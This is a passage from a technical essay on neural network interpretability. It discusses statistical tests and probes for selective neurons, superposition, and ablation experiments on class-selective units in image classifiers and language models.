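That figure applies when the true differences are known, but a probe has to estimate them. A probe that weights each neuron by the difference observed in the 200 photographs is about 82% accurate on new photographs. This result also depends on the neurons being independent. A probe that had to estimate their 499,500 correlations as well would need far more photographs. Restricting the 82% probe to the 109 neurons that passed at p < 0.05 lowers its accuracy to about 68%, so in this case selecting neurons by significance discards useful information.

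Helmbold and Long (2012), in *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables*, studied a more extreme version. They simulated 100,000 binary variables. The 1,000 relevant variables each matched the class, or its opposite, 60% of the time, and the other 99,000 were random. The classifier took a majority vote of the variables that best predicted the class in 100 training examples, reversing those that tended to disagree with it.

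There were too few examples to identify the relevant variables, because more than 5,000 of the irrelevant ones would have matched the class or its opposite at least 60 times by chance. Yet the vote was over 90% accurate on new examples when it included enough variables. It was most accurate when the overwhelming majority of those variables were irrelevant, and far less accurate when fewer than a quarter were.

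Helmbold and Long proved that if $k$ of the $n$ voting variables are relevant and match the class with probability $1/2 + \gamma$, while the rest are random, the chance of a wrong answer is at most

$$e^{-2\gamma^2 k^2/n}$$

The number of relevant variables is squared, while irrelevant variables only add to $n$, so a vote can still be accurate when it includes many irrelevant ones. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a vote of 1,000 relevant and 9,000 irrelevant variables is wrong at most 14% of the time.

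Both results depend on the neurons being independent. If every pair of the 1,000 weak neurons had a noise correlation of just 0.01, and all the neurons were slightly more active for the same class, $D^2$ would fall from 10 to 0.9 and accuracy from 94% to 68%. The shared noise would shift every neuron in the same direction as the class does, so averaging could not remove it. If half the neurons preferred each class, the same correlation would not reduce accuracy, because subtracting one half's activity from the other's would cancel the shared noise. A list of 1,000 t-statistics omits the correlations, so it isn't enough to tell these situations apart.

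The random circuits that Sederberg and Nemenman simulated resemble this third case. The weak selectivity of their average cell corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.14 standard deviations. In one circuit, a linear classifier was 83% accurate when it used every cell, 76% when it used only the 100 inhibitory cells, and 78% when it used 100 randomly chosen excitatory cells. A small random sample did nearly as well as the whole circuit, so no particular group of cells held the information.

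### Rotating the axes

The last case is about the choice of axes. Suppose neuron 1's class means differ by 2 standard deviations and neuron 2's do not differ, and the two are independent with equal variance. Now replace them with two mixtures:

$$y_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad y_2 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The standard deviations are still 1, but each mixture's class means differ by 1.41, so there are now two selective neurons instead of one. The joint separation is still 2, because 1.41² + 1.41² ≈ 2², and the best accuracy is still 84%. Any linear readout of the original neurons has an exact equivalent for the mixtures. Guyon and Elisseeff rotate in the other direction, from two equally useful variables to one that holds all the class information.

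Rotating a layer's axes can turn a single selective neuron into the third case. If one neuron separates the classes by 3.16 standard deviations and the other 999 don't respond to class, then class explains 71% of that neuron's variance, and the neuron stays on the list even under the strictest correction. A rotation can spread the same difference evenly over all 1,000 coordinates. Each coordinate then has a difference of only 0.1 standard deviations, and the list is probably empty, although the layer carries exactly the same information as before.

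Whether such a rotation changes the network depends on what happens to the activations next. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. If a researcher transforms the embeddings and applies the inverse transformation to the weights applied to them, the model behaves identically but every coordinate has a new meaning, so there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to be meaningful on its own.

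In a layer with an activation function such as ReLU, the function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the values that go into it changes what the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis. This gives features some tendency to line up with the axes during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### More features than neurons

A network may have to spread each feature over several neurons because it has too few neurons to give each feature its own. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as a colour or a dog's snout, though Elhage and colleagues note that the word is hard to define. They use the term superposition for when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space.

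A space with $n$ dimensions can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Features that use these directions interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like weak activity in others. Sparse features, meaning those absent from most inputs, interfere less because they are seldom active together.

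Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

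Suppose the two dimensions of the pentagon are neurons, and the first feature points along neuron 1. The five features then change the two activations as follows:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 is selective for all five features and neuron 2 for four. The network recovers the features by measuring how far the activations point in each feature's direction. When only feature 1 is active, the measurements for features 1 to 5 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative values, and subtracting a constant first can remove the small positive ones too.

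This fails when features 2 and 5 are active together. Their effects on neuron 2 cancel, and neuron 1 ends up at 0.62. The measurement is 0.62 for feature 1, which is absent, and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. If each feature is independently present in 10% of inputs, features 2 and 5 occur together in only 1%, so the mistake has little effect on the network's overall performance.

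*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that when there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, so neurons have to be polysemantic. This argument assumes that the network represents all the features. Elhage and colleagues also warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

If they do apply, weakly selective neurons should be common. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a random direction has a component of about 0.03 on a typical neuron. A feature that separates two classes by 3.16 standard deviations along its own direction would separate them by about 0.1 on a typical neuron, as in the third case.

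Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found evidence of superposition in language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, they looked for over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they found neurons that each responded to many unrelated word sequences, while several neurons together identified a specific sequence, such as "social security". Based on the sizes of the weights, they estimate that the first quarter of the MLP layers use superposition substantially more than the rest. In middle layers, some features seemed to have their own neuron.

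### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists found something similar in brain recordings. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. Many cells had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations of several aspects of the task. The team could still read each aspect from the population's activity even after removing individual cells' selectivity for it from the data.

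Rigotti and colleagues argue that the mixing is useful because it is non-linear: a cell's response to one aspect depends on another. The case of the two neurons and their product illustrates why. A linear readout of those neurons fails, but suppose a third neuron, $m$, outputs 1 when both are +1 and 0 otherwise. The class is then

$$x_1 x_2 = 4m - x_1 - x_2 - 1$$

which a linear readout can compute. The third neuron has made the class accessible to any neuron in the next layer. A t-test would find it, with a mean of 0.5 for class A and 0 for class B, but would still miss the other two neurons in the sum.

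The mixture of variables a neuron responds to varies from cell to cell. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, this produces a continuous spectrum of selectivity rather than distinct categories of cell. If 1,000 neurons' class differences follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest in magnitude will be about 0.34. That difference is real and would hold up on new inputs, but the neuron is only the extreme member of a continuous population, and naming it after the class makes it sound like a different kind of neuron.

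Significance tests are particularly uninformative in such populations. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a reservoir, a network with fixed random connections, and used an ANOVA to test its 1,000 neurons for an interaction between an animal's choice and the phase of the task. Over 30 simulations, 99.9% of the neurons showed this interaction at p < 0.05. Because the connections were random and fixed, this mixing needed no training.

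### Testing all the neurons together

The t-test has a direct extension to several neurons, called Hotelling's T squared. It replaces the single difference in means with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$T^2 = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\, \hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}^\top S^{-1} \hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$$

Here $\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ and $S$ are the differences and the covariance matrix estimated from the sample. For one neuron, T squared is the square of Student's t. With 100 photographs per class, neuron 1 in the second case has an expected squared t of about 12.5, while the pair has a T squared of about 128. Multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA) extends this test to three or more classes.

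These tests need more inputs than neurons, because otherwise the covariance matrix has no inverse. T squared can't be calculated for 1,000 neurons and 200 photographs, for example. Both tests compare means, so they miss the first case. They also give only one p-value for the whole layer. With enough photographs, that p-value will almost always be significant for a hidden layer of any working classifier, because the network's answer depends on that layer.

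Probes are more common in machine learning, partly because they give an accuracy instead of a p-value. They have to be tested on inputs that were not used to fit them. With 1,000 neurons and 200 photographs, a linear probe can nearly always classify its training photographs perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled. Related inputs, such as several passages from one article, should all go in the training set or all go in the test set.

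Testing a probe on held-out inputs doesn't always rule out memorisation. A probe for parts of speech may learn that "table" is a noun, and "table" will appear in the test sentences too. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this kind of memorisation. They gave each word a random label, which the probe could only learn by memorising, and subtracted its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. They called the difference "selectivity", which is a different measure from the selectivity of a neuron.

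The choice of inputs matters as much for probes as for t-tests. Gurnee and colleagues consider a probe meant to detect politicians. It may instead detect anything political if the other inputs are names of people who are not politicians, or any person's name if the other inputs are random words.

A more powerful, non-linear probe could solve the first case, but the probe may itself be computing the class from information that the network never combines. A successful probe of any kind shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

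Sparse probes are a compromise between testing one neuron and using the whole layer. They can give weight to at most $k$ neurons, so fitting one with $k = 1$ amounts to searching for the best single detector, while a larger $k$ allows small combinations. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such a small probe can't memorise much. But the best combination is hard to find, because a layer of 4,096 neurons has nearly ten quadrillion sets of five.

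To keep the search manageable, Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the neurons with the largest difference in means. This filter scores each neuron separately, so it would discard neuron 2 in the second case and both neurons in the first before the joint search began. A sparse probe of this kind therefore finds good combinations only among neurons that are individually selective.

### What a probe's weights mean

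A neuron can have a large weight in a successful linear probe without being selective for either class. In the second case, the best probe weights neurons 1 and 2 in the ratio 1 to −0.95, but neuron 2 has no class preference, and its weight serves to cancel noise. Someone who took the weights as a measure of selectivity would wrongly conclude that the two neurons prefer opposite classes almost equally strongly.

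Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this problem for brain recordings. In their example, the class means differ by 3 units in one recording channel and not at all in a second, and the channels' noise is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92. The second channel's weight is twice as large partly because that channel varies less. If both channels had a standard deviation of 1, the second would still have about three-quarters of the first one's weight.

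They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. The opposite error is also possible, since a channel that contains the signal may get a small weight.

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights $\mathbf{w}$ into a pattern $\mathbf{a}$:

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\Sigma_x \mathbf{w}}{\operatorname{var}(\hat{s})}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over all inputs and $\hat{s}$ is the probe's output. Each entry of the pattern measures how strongly one neuron varies with that output. In their example and in the second case, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), correctly assigning the class signal to the first channel or neuron. Brain researchers still use the method. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings for the same reason, that weights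 can fall on sources with no relevant signal.

But as Haufe and colleagues point out, when a probe predicts a single target, the pattern is approximately the covariance of each neuron with the class label. For a least-squares probe, it is exactly proportional to that covariance. The correction therefore returns the researcher to a univariate analysis, which gives neuron 2 a score of zero, even though the joint model was fitted to get beyond single neurons.

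The pattern and the weights answer different questions, and neither says how much a neuron contributes to the probe's accuracy. To find that out, a researcher can refit the probe without the neuron:

| Measure, for the second case | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in class means | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probe weight (neuron 1 = 1) | 1 | −0.95 |
| Pattern (neuron 1 = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost when refitting without the neuron | 29 points | 19 points |

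Refitting without one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that matter as a group. If two neurons are near-duplicates, removing either one has almost no effect, even when the pair is the only source of information about the class. In the third case, removing any one of the 1,000 neurons lowers $D^2$ only from 10 to 9.99, so a researcher who refitted without each neuron in turn would conclude that none of them mattered.

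### Nearly every unit passes: a study of planning

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested single units and a whole layer on the same data. They gave language models 1,040 planning questions from eight tasks, such as listing the actions available in a given situation or finding a fact that can never become true. They estimated two difficulties for each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. One is the difficulty of reasoning about individual actions and their immediate effects, and the other is the difficulty of working out which situations are reachable.

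They then recorded 5,120 units in layer 52 of the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, and calculated how strongly each unit's activation correlated with each difficulty. A unit counted as selective for whichever difficulty it correlated with more strongly, if that correlation was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. 2,643 units were selective for the first difficulty, 2,317 for the second, and only 160 for neither.

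With 1,040 questions, a unit can pass with a correlation of about 0.06, which means difficulty explains only 0.4% of its variance. The questions are also far from independent. Much of a question's estimated difficulty comes from its task, and each task has its own wording and answer format. A unit that responded only to the instruction to answer with a list could easily pass as selective for difficulty.

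Huang and colleagues gave the probes a harder test by fitting them on seven tasks and testing them on the eighth. For each of the two difficulties, they fitted one probe to the whole layer and another to the 50 units most correlated with that difficulty, choosing those units again for every split. The whole layer predicted both difficulties better, with a mean squared error of 1.25 for the first and 4.18 for the second, compared with 1.53 and 4.75 for the top 50 units.

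Averaged over the two difficulties, the error was 2.72 for the layer and 3.14 for the top 50 units. A probe on hidden states trained with shuffled difficulties had an error of 4.24, and a baseline given only each question's task had an error of 4.00. Fifty units per difficulty therefore captured much, but not all, of what the layer could predict. The comparison slightly favours the whole layer, since Huang and colleagues had picked layer 52 because its full probe did best on the held-out tasks.

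They conclude that the information is not concentrated in a few units. The result fits a distributed code, but it doesn't rule out a small set of units that works well. The 50 units with the strongest individual correlations may carry much of the same information, like the two selective neurons whose noise correlates at 0.95. Fifty units chosen for their combined performance might have come closer to matching the full layer.

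Huang and colleagues' rule assigns each unit to only one difficulty, so their two top-50 lists could not have overlapped. They still take the lack of overlap as evidence that the two planning abilities occupy partially separable parts of the layer's activity.

Comparing lists of units is a poor way to test whether two abilities use separate directions. Suppose one ability corresponds to the sum of two units' activations and the other to their difference. These directions are at right angles, so a readout can measure either ability without interference from the other, yet both units contribute equally to both abilities. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) make the same point about the brain in *The geometry of cognition*, where separable signals can coexist with a continuum of cells that respond to mixtures of them. The units in the planning study are also coordinates of the layer's output,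 and no activation function acts on each one separately. So, as with word embeddings, there is little reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful, and a different set of axes could have produced different lists from the same model.

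## Do image classifiers need their class-selective neurons?

Tests and probes can't show whether a network uses its class-selective neurons, so several teams have removed them from image classifiers. The first results, from 2018, seemed to contradict each other.

### Removing one neuron at a time

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) investigated why some networks do well on new inputs while others only memorise their training data. They set more and more units to zero and found that networks trained on partly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster than those trained on correct labels. Networks that generalised well seemed to depend less on individual units. The team then tested whether class-selective units mattered more than others.

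They used three networks: a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated a class selectivity index, which compares the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most with its mean activation for the other classes. They then set the unit's output to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

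On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many highly selective units had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Mutual information was no better than the selectivity index at predicting which units mattered.

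Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly class-selective units might even be harmful. This was partly because batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activations, made networks more robust to losing units and also made their units less class-selective. They warned that studying highly selective units could mislead researchers, but noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for other features.

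### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on individual classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They repeated the experiment with networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A loss of 50 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.14 points.

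For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of this could be chance, because the worst-hit of 365 classes will show a sizable loss even if the changes are random. If removing a unit changed whether the network was right for a random 5% of photographs, with as many gains as losses, the worst-hit class would lose about 5 points with 200 test photographs per class, as in Places. In ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 test photographs each, it would lose about 11. The losses for waterfalls and youth hostels are much too large to be chance. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of units, and the worst-hit class generally lost less than when they removed single units.

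They confirmed that selective units tended to matter less for overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more removing it lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class. To see whether selectivity could identify that class, they trained a simple model on units from three networks and tested it on units from two others. Given a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, the model picked the right class for only 38% of units, though that is far better than guessing.

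The losses grew when Zhou and colleagues removed several units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal hurt a given class most. On average, the class lost about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues seem to have chosen the units and measured the losses on the same photographs, which would exaggerate the losses somewhat.

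Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by ranking units on training photographs and measuring the damage on new ones. They tested how well VGG-16, trained on the same 365 scenes, could distinguish one scene from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all classes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

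The other scenes showed the same pattern. Removing a scene's top 20 units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average. A small group of units can therefore be crucial to a class, but this doesn't make the units specialised for it. With 20 important units for each of 365 scenes and only 512 units in the layer, the average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 scenes. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also help in recognising other scenes.

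Some researchers still judge neurons by their effect on overall accuracy. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removes each neuron in turn and calls it critical if test accuracy falls substantially. This test could easily miss a neuron that matters a great deal to one class out of hundreds.

### Comparing layers and removing groups

Pooling neurons from different layers can also hide a positive relationship between selectivity and importance. Suppose three neurons in an early layer have selectivity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 3, 4 and 5 points respectively. Three neurons in a later layer score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 0, 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective neurons matter more, and the rank correlation is 1. Across all six neurons, it is −0.54,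 because the later layer's neurons are more selective but removing them lowers accuracy less. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found this pattern in small fully connected networks. They ranked neurons by selectivity or mutual information and removed them cumulatively, averaging over 35 to 50 networks for each set-up. Both rankings were good guides to which neurons mattered within a single layer of a ReLU network, but not across the whole network. This probably doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately. They found that the early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation and the later layers showed no relationship.

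In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) did find a negative correlation in later layers between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. They removed units one at a time from two fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19. The correlation was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19 in the first of these layers, but only about −0.1 for both networks in the second. Removing some selective units even improved performance, but the gains were tiny. In their example, the network's error fell by about 0.05%.

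Kanda and colleagues then looked at 597 AlexNet units that were relatively selective and whose removal had reduced the total error. Removing such a unit typically made the network worse at the unit's own category and better at the others. Because they had picked units whose removal helped overall, the improvement on the other categories was almost inevitable, but the selection didn't guarantee the loss on the unit's own category. When they removed many units at once, the network did best when the remaining units were a mixture of selective and less selective ones. The paper is therefore weaker evidence against selective units than its title suggests.

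Experiments that silence larger groups of units show clearer damage to the recognition of particular categories. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet to tell images apart without labels. They used t-tests, corrected for the number of tests, to find units that responded more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. Then they trained a classifier on the network's output and set each group of units to zero in turn. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the classifier's top five guesses.

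Removing the face units lowered accuracy by 53.2 points on the ten ImageNet categories that depended on them most, which included several breeds of dog. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same categories by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten categories using one set of images and measured the changes in accuracy on another. Removing random groups of the same size did not concentrate the losses in particular categories. Removing a group tended to lower accuracy more on categories that activated it more strongly, with an average correlation of 0.57. These t-tests found groups of units that the classifier used, although the "face" units also mattered for dogs.

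More recent work has produced similar results in other models. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) studies a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet. Suppressing its face-selective units impaired face identification, while suppressing its units for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected it. In Kawamura and colleagues' audio model, silencing 26 neurons shared between classical music and jazz hurt performance on those genres more than silencing random neurons did.

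But a group of neurons can also be selective for one class and matter more for others. In a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) removed the pattern of activity that correlated most with a class. In the deeper half of the network, this hurt performance on other classes more than on the class itself. One possible reason is inhibition, since a neuron that is active for cats may help the network by lowering the score for "dog".

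### Why ablation cannot settle the question

Removing neurons one at a time, or refitting a probe without each one in turn, can miss neurons that duplicate each other. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measures this redundancy among attention heads rather than neurons, in models that take both images and text. Attention heads move information between positions. In one model, switching off 21 heads together changed many answers, but in 85.5% of those cases switching off any one head alone would not have changed the answer. In another model that share was only 35.3%, so redundancy varies a lot between networks. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model that used a feature even though removing any one unit that carried it made almost no difference.

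Removing a neuron can also correct as many errors as it causes. Suppose a neuron in the small classifier responds to pointed ears and raises the score for "cat". Without it, the network misses 30 more cats but stops mistaking 30 dogs for cats. Its overall accuracy stays the same, although 60 of its answers change.

The replacement value matters too. Neuron 17, which responds to low horizontal edges, has an average activation of about 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Setting it to zero puts it five standard deviations below its average, probably lower than it ever was in training. If its weight to the "frog" output were 0.5, the frog score would fall by about 2.5 for every photograph. The resulting mistakes would have little to do with the information the neuron normally carries. Holding the neuron at its average of 5 would avoid this, but the average isn't always a better choice. For a neuron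 that outputs 10 for one photograph in ten and zero for the rest, the average is 1, a value it never produces.

On CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing neurons' activations with their averages lowered accuracy more than setting them to zero. Amjad and colleagues found the reverse in a few cases. Removing many neurons is especially disruptive because the next layer receives combinations of activations that it never received in training. Some of the damage may therefore come from this disruption rather than from losing the neurons' information. Removing the same number of random neurons is a useful control, but only if their usual activations are about as large as those of the class-selective neurons.

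Even a perfect ablation of a neuron would show only whether the trained network depends on it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that training adjusted all the other weights with that neuron present. Even if removing it hurts performance, the network might have learned the task equally well without selective neurons.

### Training networks to be less selective

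Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing what the network was trained to do. Training normally reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They added a term for selectivity:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity index, taken over the units in each layer and then over the layers. The average excludes the output layer because its units have to be selective. Selectivity raises the loss when $\alpha$ is negative and lowers it when $\alpha$ is positive. If $\alpha$ is −1 and the average index is 0.35, the penalty is 0.35, and reducing the index to 0.22 lowers the penalty by 0.13. Training will therefore reduce selectivity as long as the classification loss rises by less than the penalty falls.

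They trained 20 networks for each setting. With no penalty, ResNet18 had an average index of 0.35 and was 51.6% accurate on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With $\alpha$ at −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With $\alpha$ at −3, the index was 0.12, about a third of its original value, and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy.

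Reducing class selectivity did not improve the accuracy of ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, but Leavitt and Morcos could cut the network's selectivity 2.5-fold without lowering accuracy. Cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. In a third network, similar to VGG-16, a tenfold cut lowered accuracy by about 1%.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. ResNet18 got worse even with the smallest reward tested, and fell to about 25% with the largest. The gain on Tiny ImageNet doesn't prove that selectivity had been lowering the network's accuracy, because an extra term in the loss can improve accuracy just by making it harder for a network to memorise its training data. But the reward for selectivity was also an extra term, and it lowered accuracy, so not every extra term would have helped.

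A network could avoid the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to mixtures of them, as a rotation does. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the mixture with the highest class selectivity. In most layers this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not just moved into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers the maximum hardly changed, so highly class-selective mixtures still existed close to the output even when the single units were much less selective.

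A network could also lower the index by adding a constant to a neuron's activations, which leaves the differences between class means unchanged. Leavitt and Morcos's comparisons suggest that the penalty did more than this, and selectivity also fell on a second measure. But class means can differ even when the index is low, and many neurons in their least selective networks might still show significant class differences in an ANOVA. The experiment shows that these networks can do without a high selectivity index, but not that they can do without differences between class means.

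In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested the same approach on altered images. Networks with less selectivity coped better with naturally occurring kinds of image damage but were worse at resisting adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool the network.

Other training choices affect how much a class depends on single neurons. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout, which switches off random units during training, in its last convolutional layer. Removing one unit from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-hit class, but removing one from the previous layer did more. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) trained small networks to recognise digits and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each digit. Contributions were less even when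 training penalised large weights, which produced a few hub neurons that mattered for several digits.

### Selective neurons early in training

If trained networks can manage with so little class selectivity, it's puzzling that they develop it at all. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It fell again over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

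Removing the most selective units from the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, but even then, removing random units did more. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the early and middle layers only, with $\alpha$ at −20. The network ended up much less accurate when they applied the penalty from the start, but did about as well as an ordinary network when they waited until after the first epoch. They concluded that selective neurons in these layers help the network early in training and are mostly no longer needed afterwards.

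They suggest that a new network behaves almost like a linear one, so later layers can rely on crude class signals from earlier layers. They present this as speculation, though it fits their finding that early and late layers represent images in similar ways at first. A milder penalty ($\alpha = -1$) did little harm even when applied from the start. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also made the network much worse, so part of the damage may come from disturbing the network at a sensitive stage rather than from the lack of selective neurons.

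### Classes and other features

These experiments are good evidence that an image classifier doesn't need highly class-selective neurons in its early and middle layers once training is under way. The most selective neurons in those layers therefore aren't necessarily the most important. The conclusion is weaker for layers near the output, where removing selective neurons does more damage.

It also doesn't follow that networks can do without neurons selective for other features. Neuron 17 responds reliably to low horizontal edges, but its class selectivity index is only 0.03, so a penalty on class selectivity would hardly affect it. In the small classifier, a neuron that outputs 10 for all five animal classes and zero for the five vehicle classes separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but its index is only 0.38.

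Some evidence suggests that such neurons matter. Leavitt and Morcos recount that Ukita found in 2018 that removing units selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones. Bau and colleagues found a unit that responded to aeroplanes in their scene classifier, which had no aeroplane class. This unit alone could distinguish aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The unit may help the network recognise airfields and hangars, but a selectivity score based on scene classes would not show that it detects aeroplanes.

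Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, propose a stricter test for features such as curves. If the network relies on single curve-selective neurons, removing them should lower accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective ones should lower it most. They would then remove directions that are equally selective for curves but combine many neurons. If that lowers accuracy more, the network relies more on a distributed code than on single neurons. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with random directions was a step towards this test, but they did not choose those directions for their selectivity.

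## Do tests find specialised units in language models?

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, rather than a short list of classes like cat and ship. Few people are interested in which neurons are selective for a single token like "the", so researchers usually ask whether some units serve a broad ability, such as grammar, arithmetic or understanding what other people believe. Several teams have looked for such units using a functional localizer, a method from brain imaging that relies on the t-test.

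### How a localizer works

A localizer compares responses to two sets of inputs that ideally differ only in whether they engage the ability of interest. Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of non-words. The areas that respond more to sentences make up that person's language network.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same contrast to 18 language models:

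1. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words, taken from the brain-imaging experiments.
2. They recorded the activations at the last token, at the output of every block of the model. Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 outputs each, which makes 131,072 units.
3. For each unit, they used Welch's t-test to compare the size of its activations for sentences and for non-words.
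4. They ranked the units by t and kept the top 1%, or about 1,310 units in Llama 3 8B.
5. They set those units to zero and tested the model on language tasks.
6. They repeated the ablation with three random sets of the same size, drawn from the remaining units.

Every model has a top 1% of units, so the evidence for a language network has to come from the last two steps. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran these on ten of the models. The intact models averaged 73.3% across three collections of language tests. They averaged 44.8% without their language units and 70.9% without random units. Ablating only the top 0.125% lowered the average to 61.0%, while ablating random sets of that size made almost no difference.

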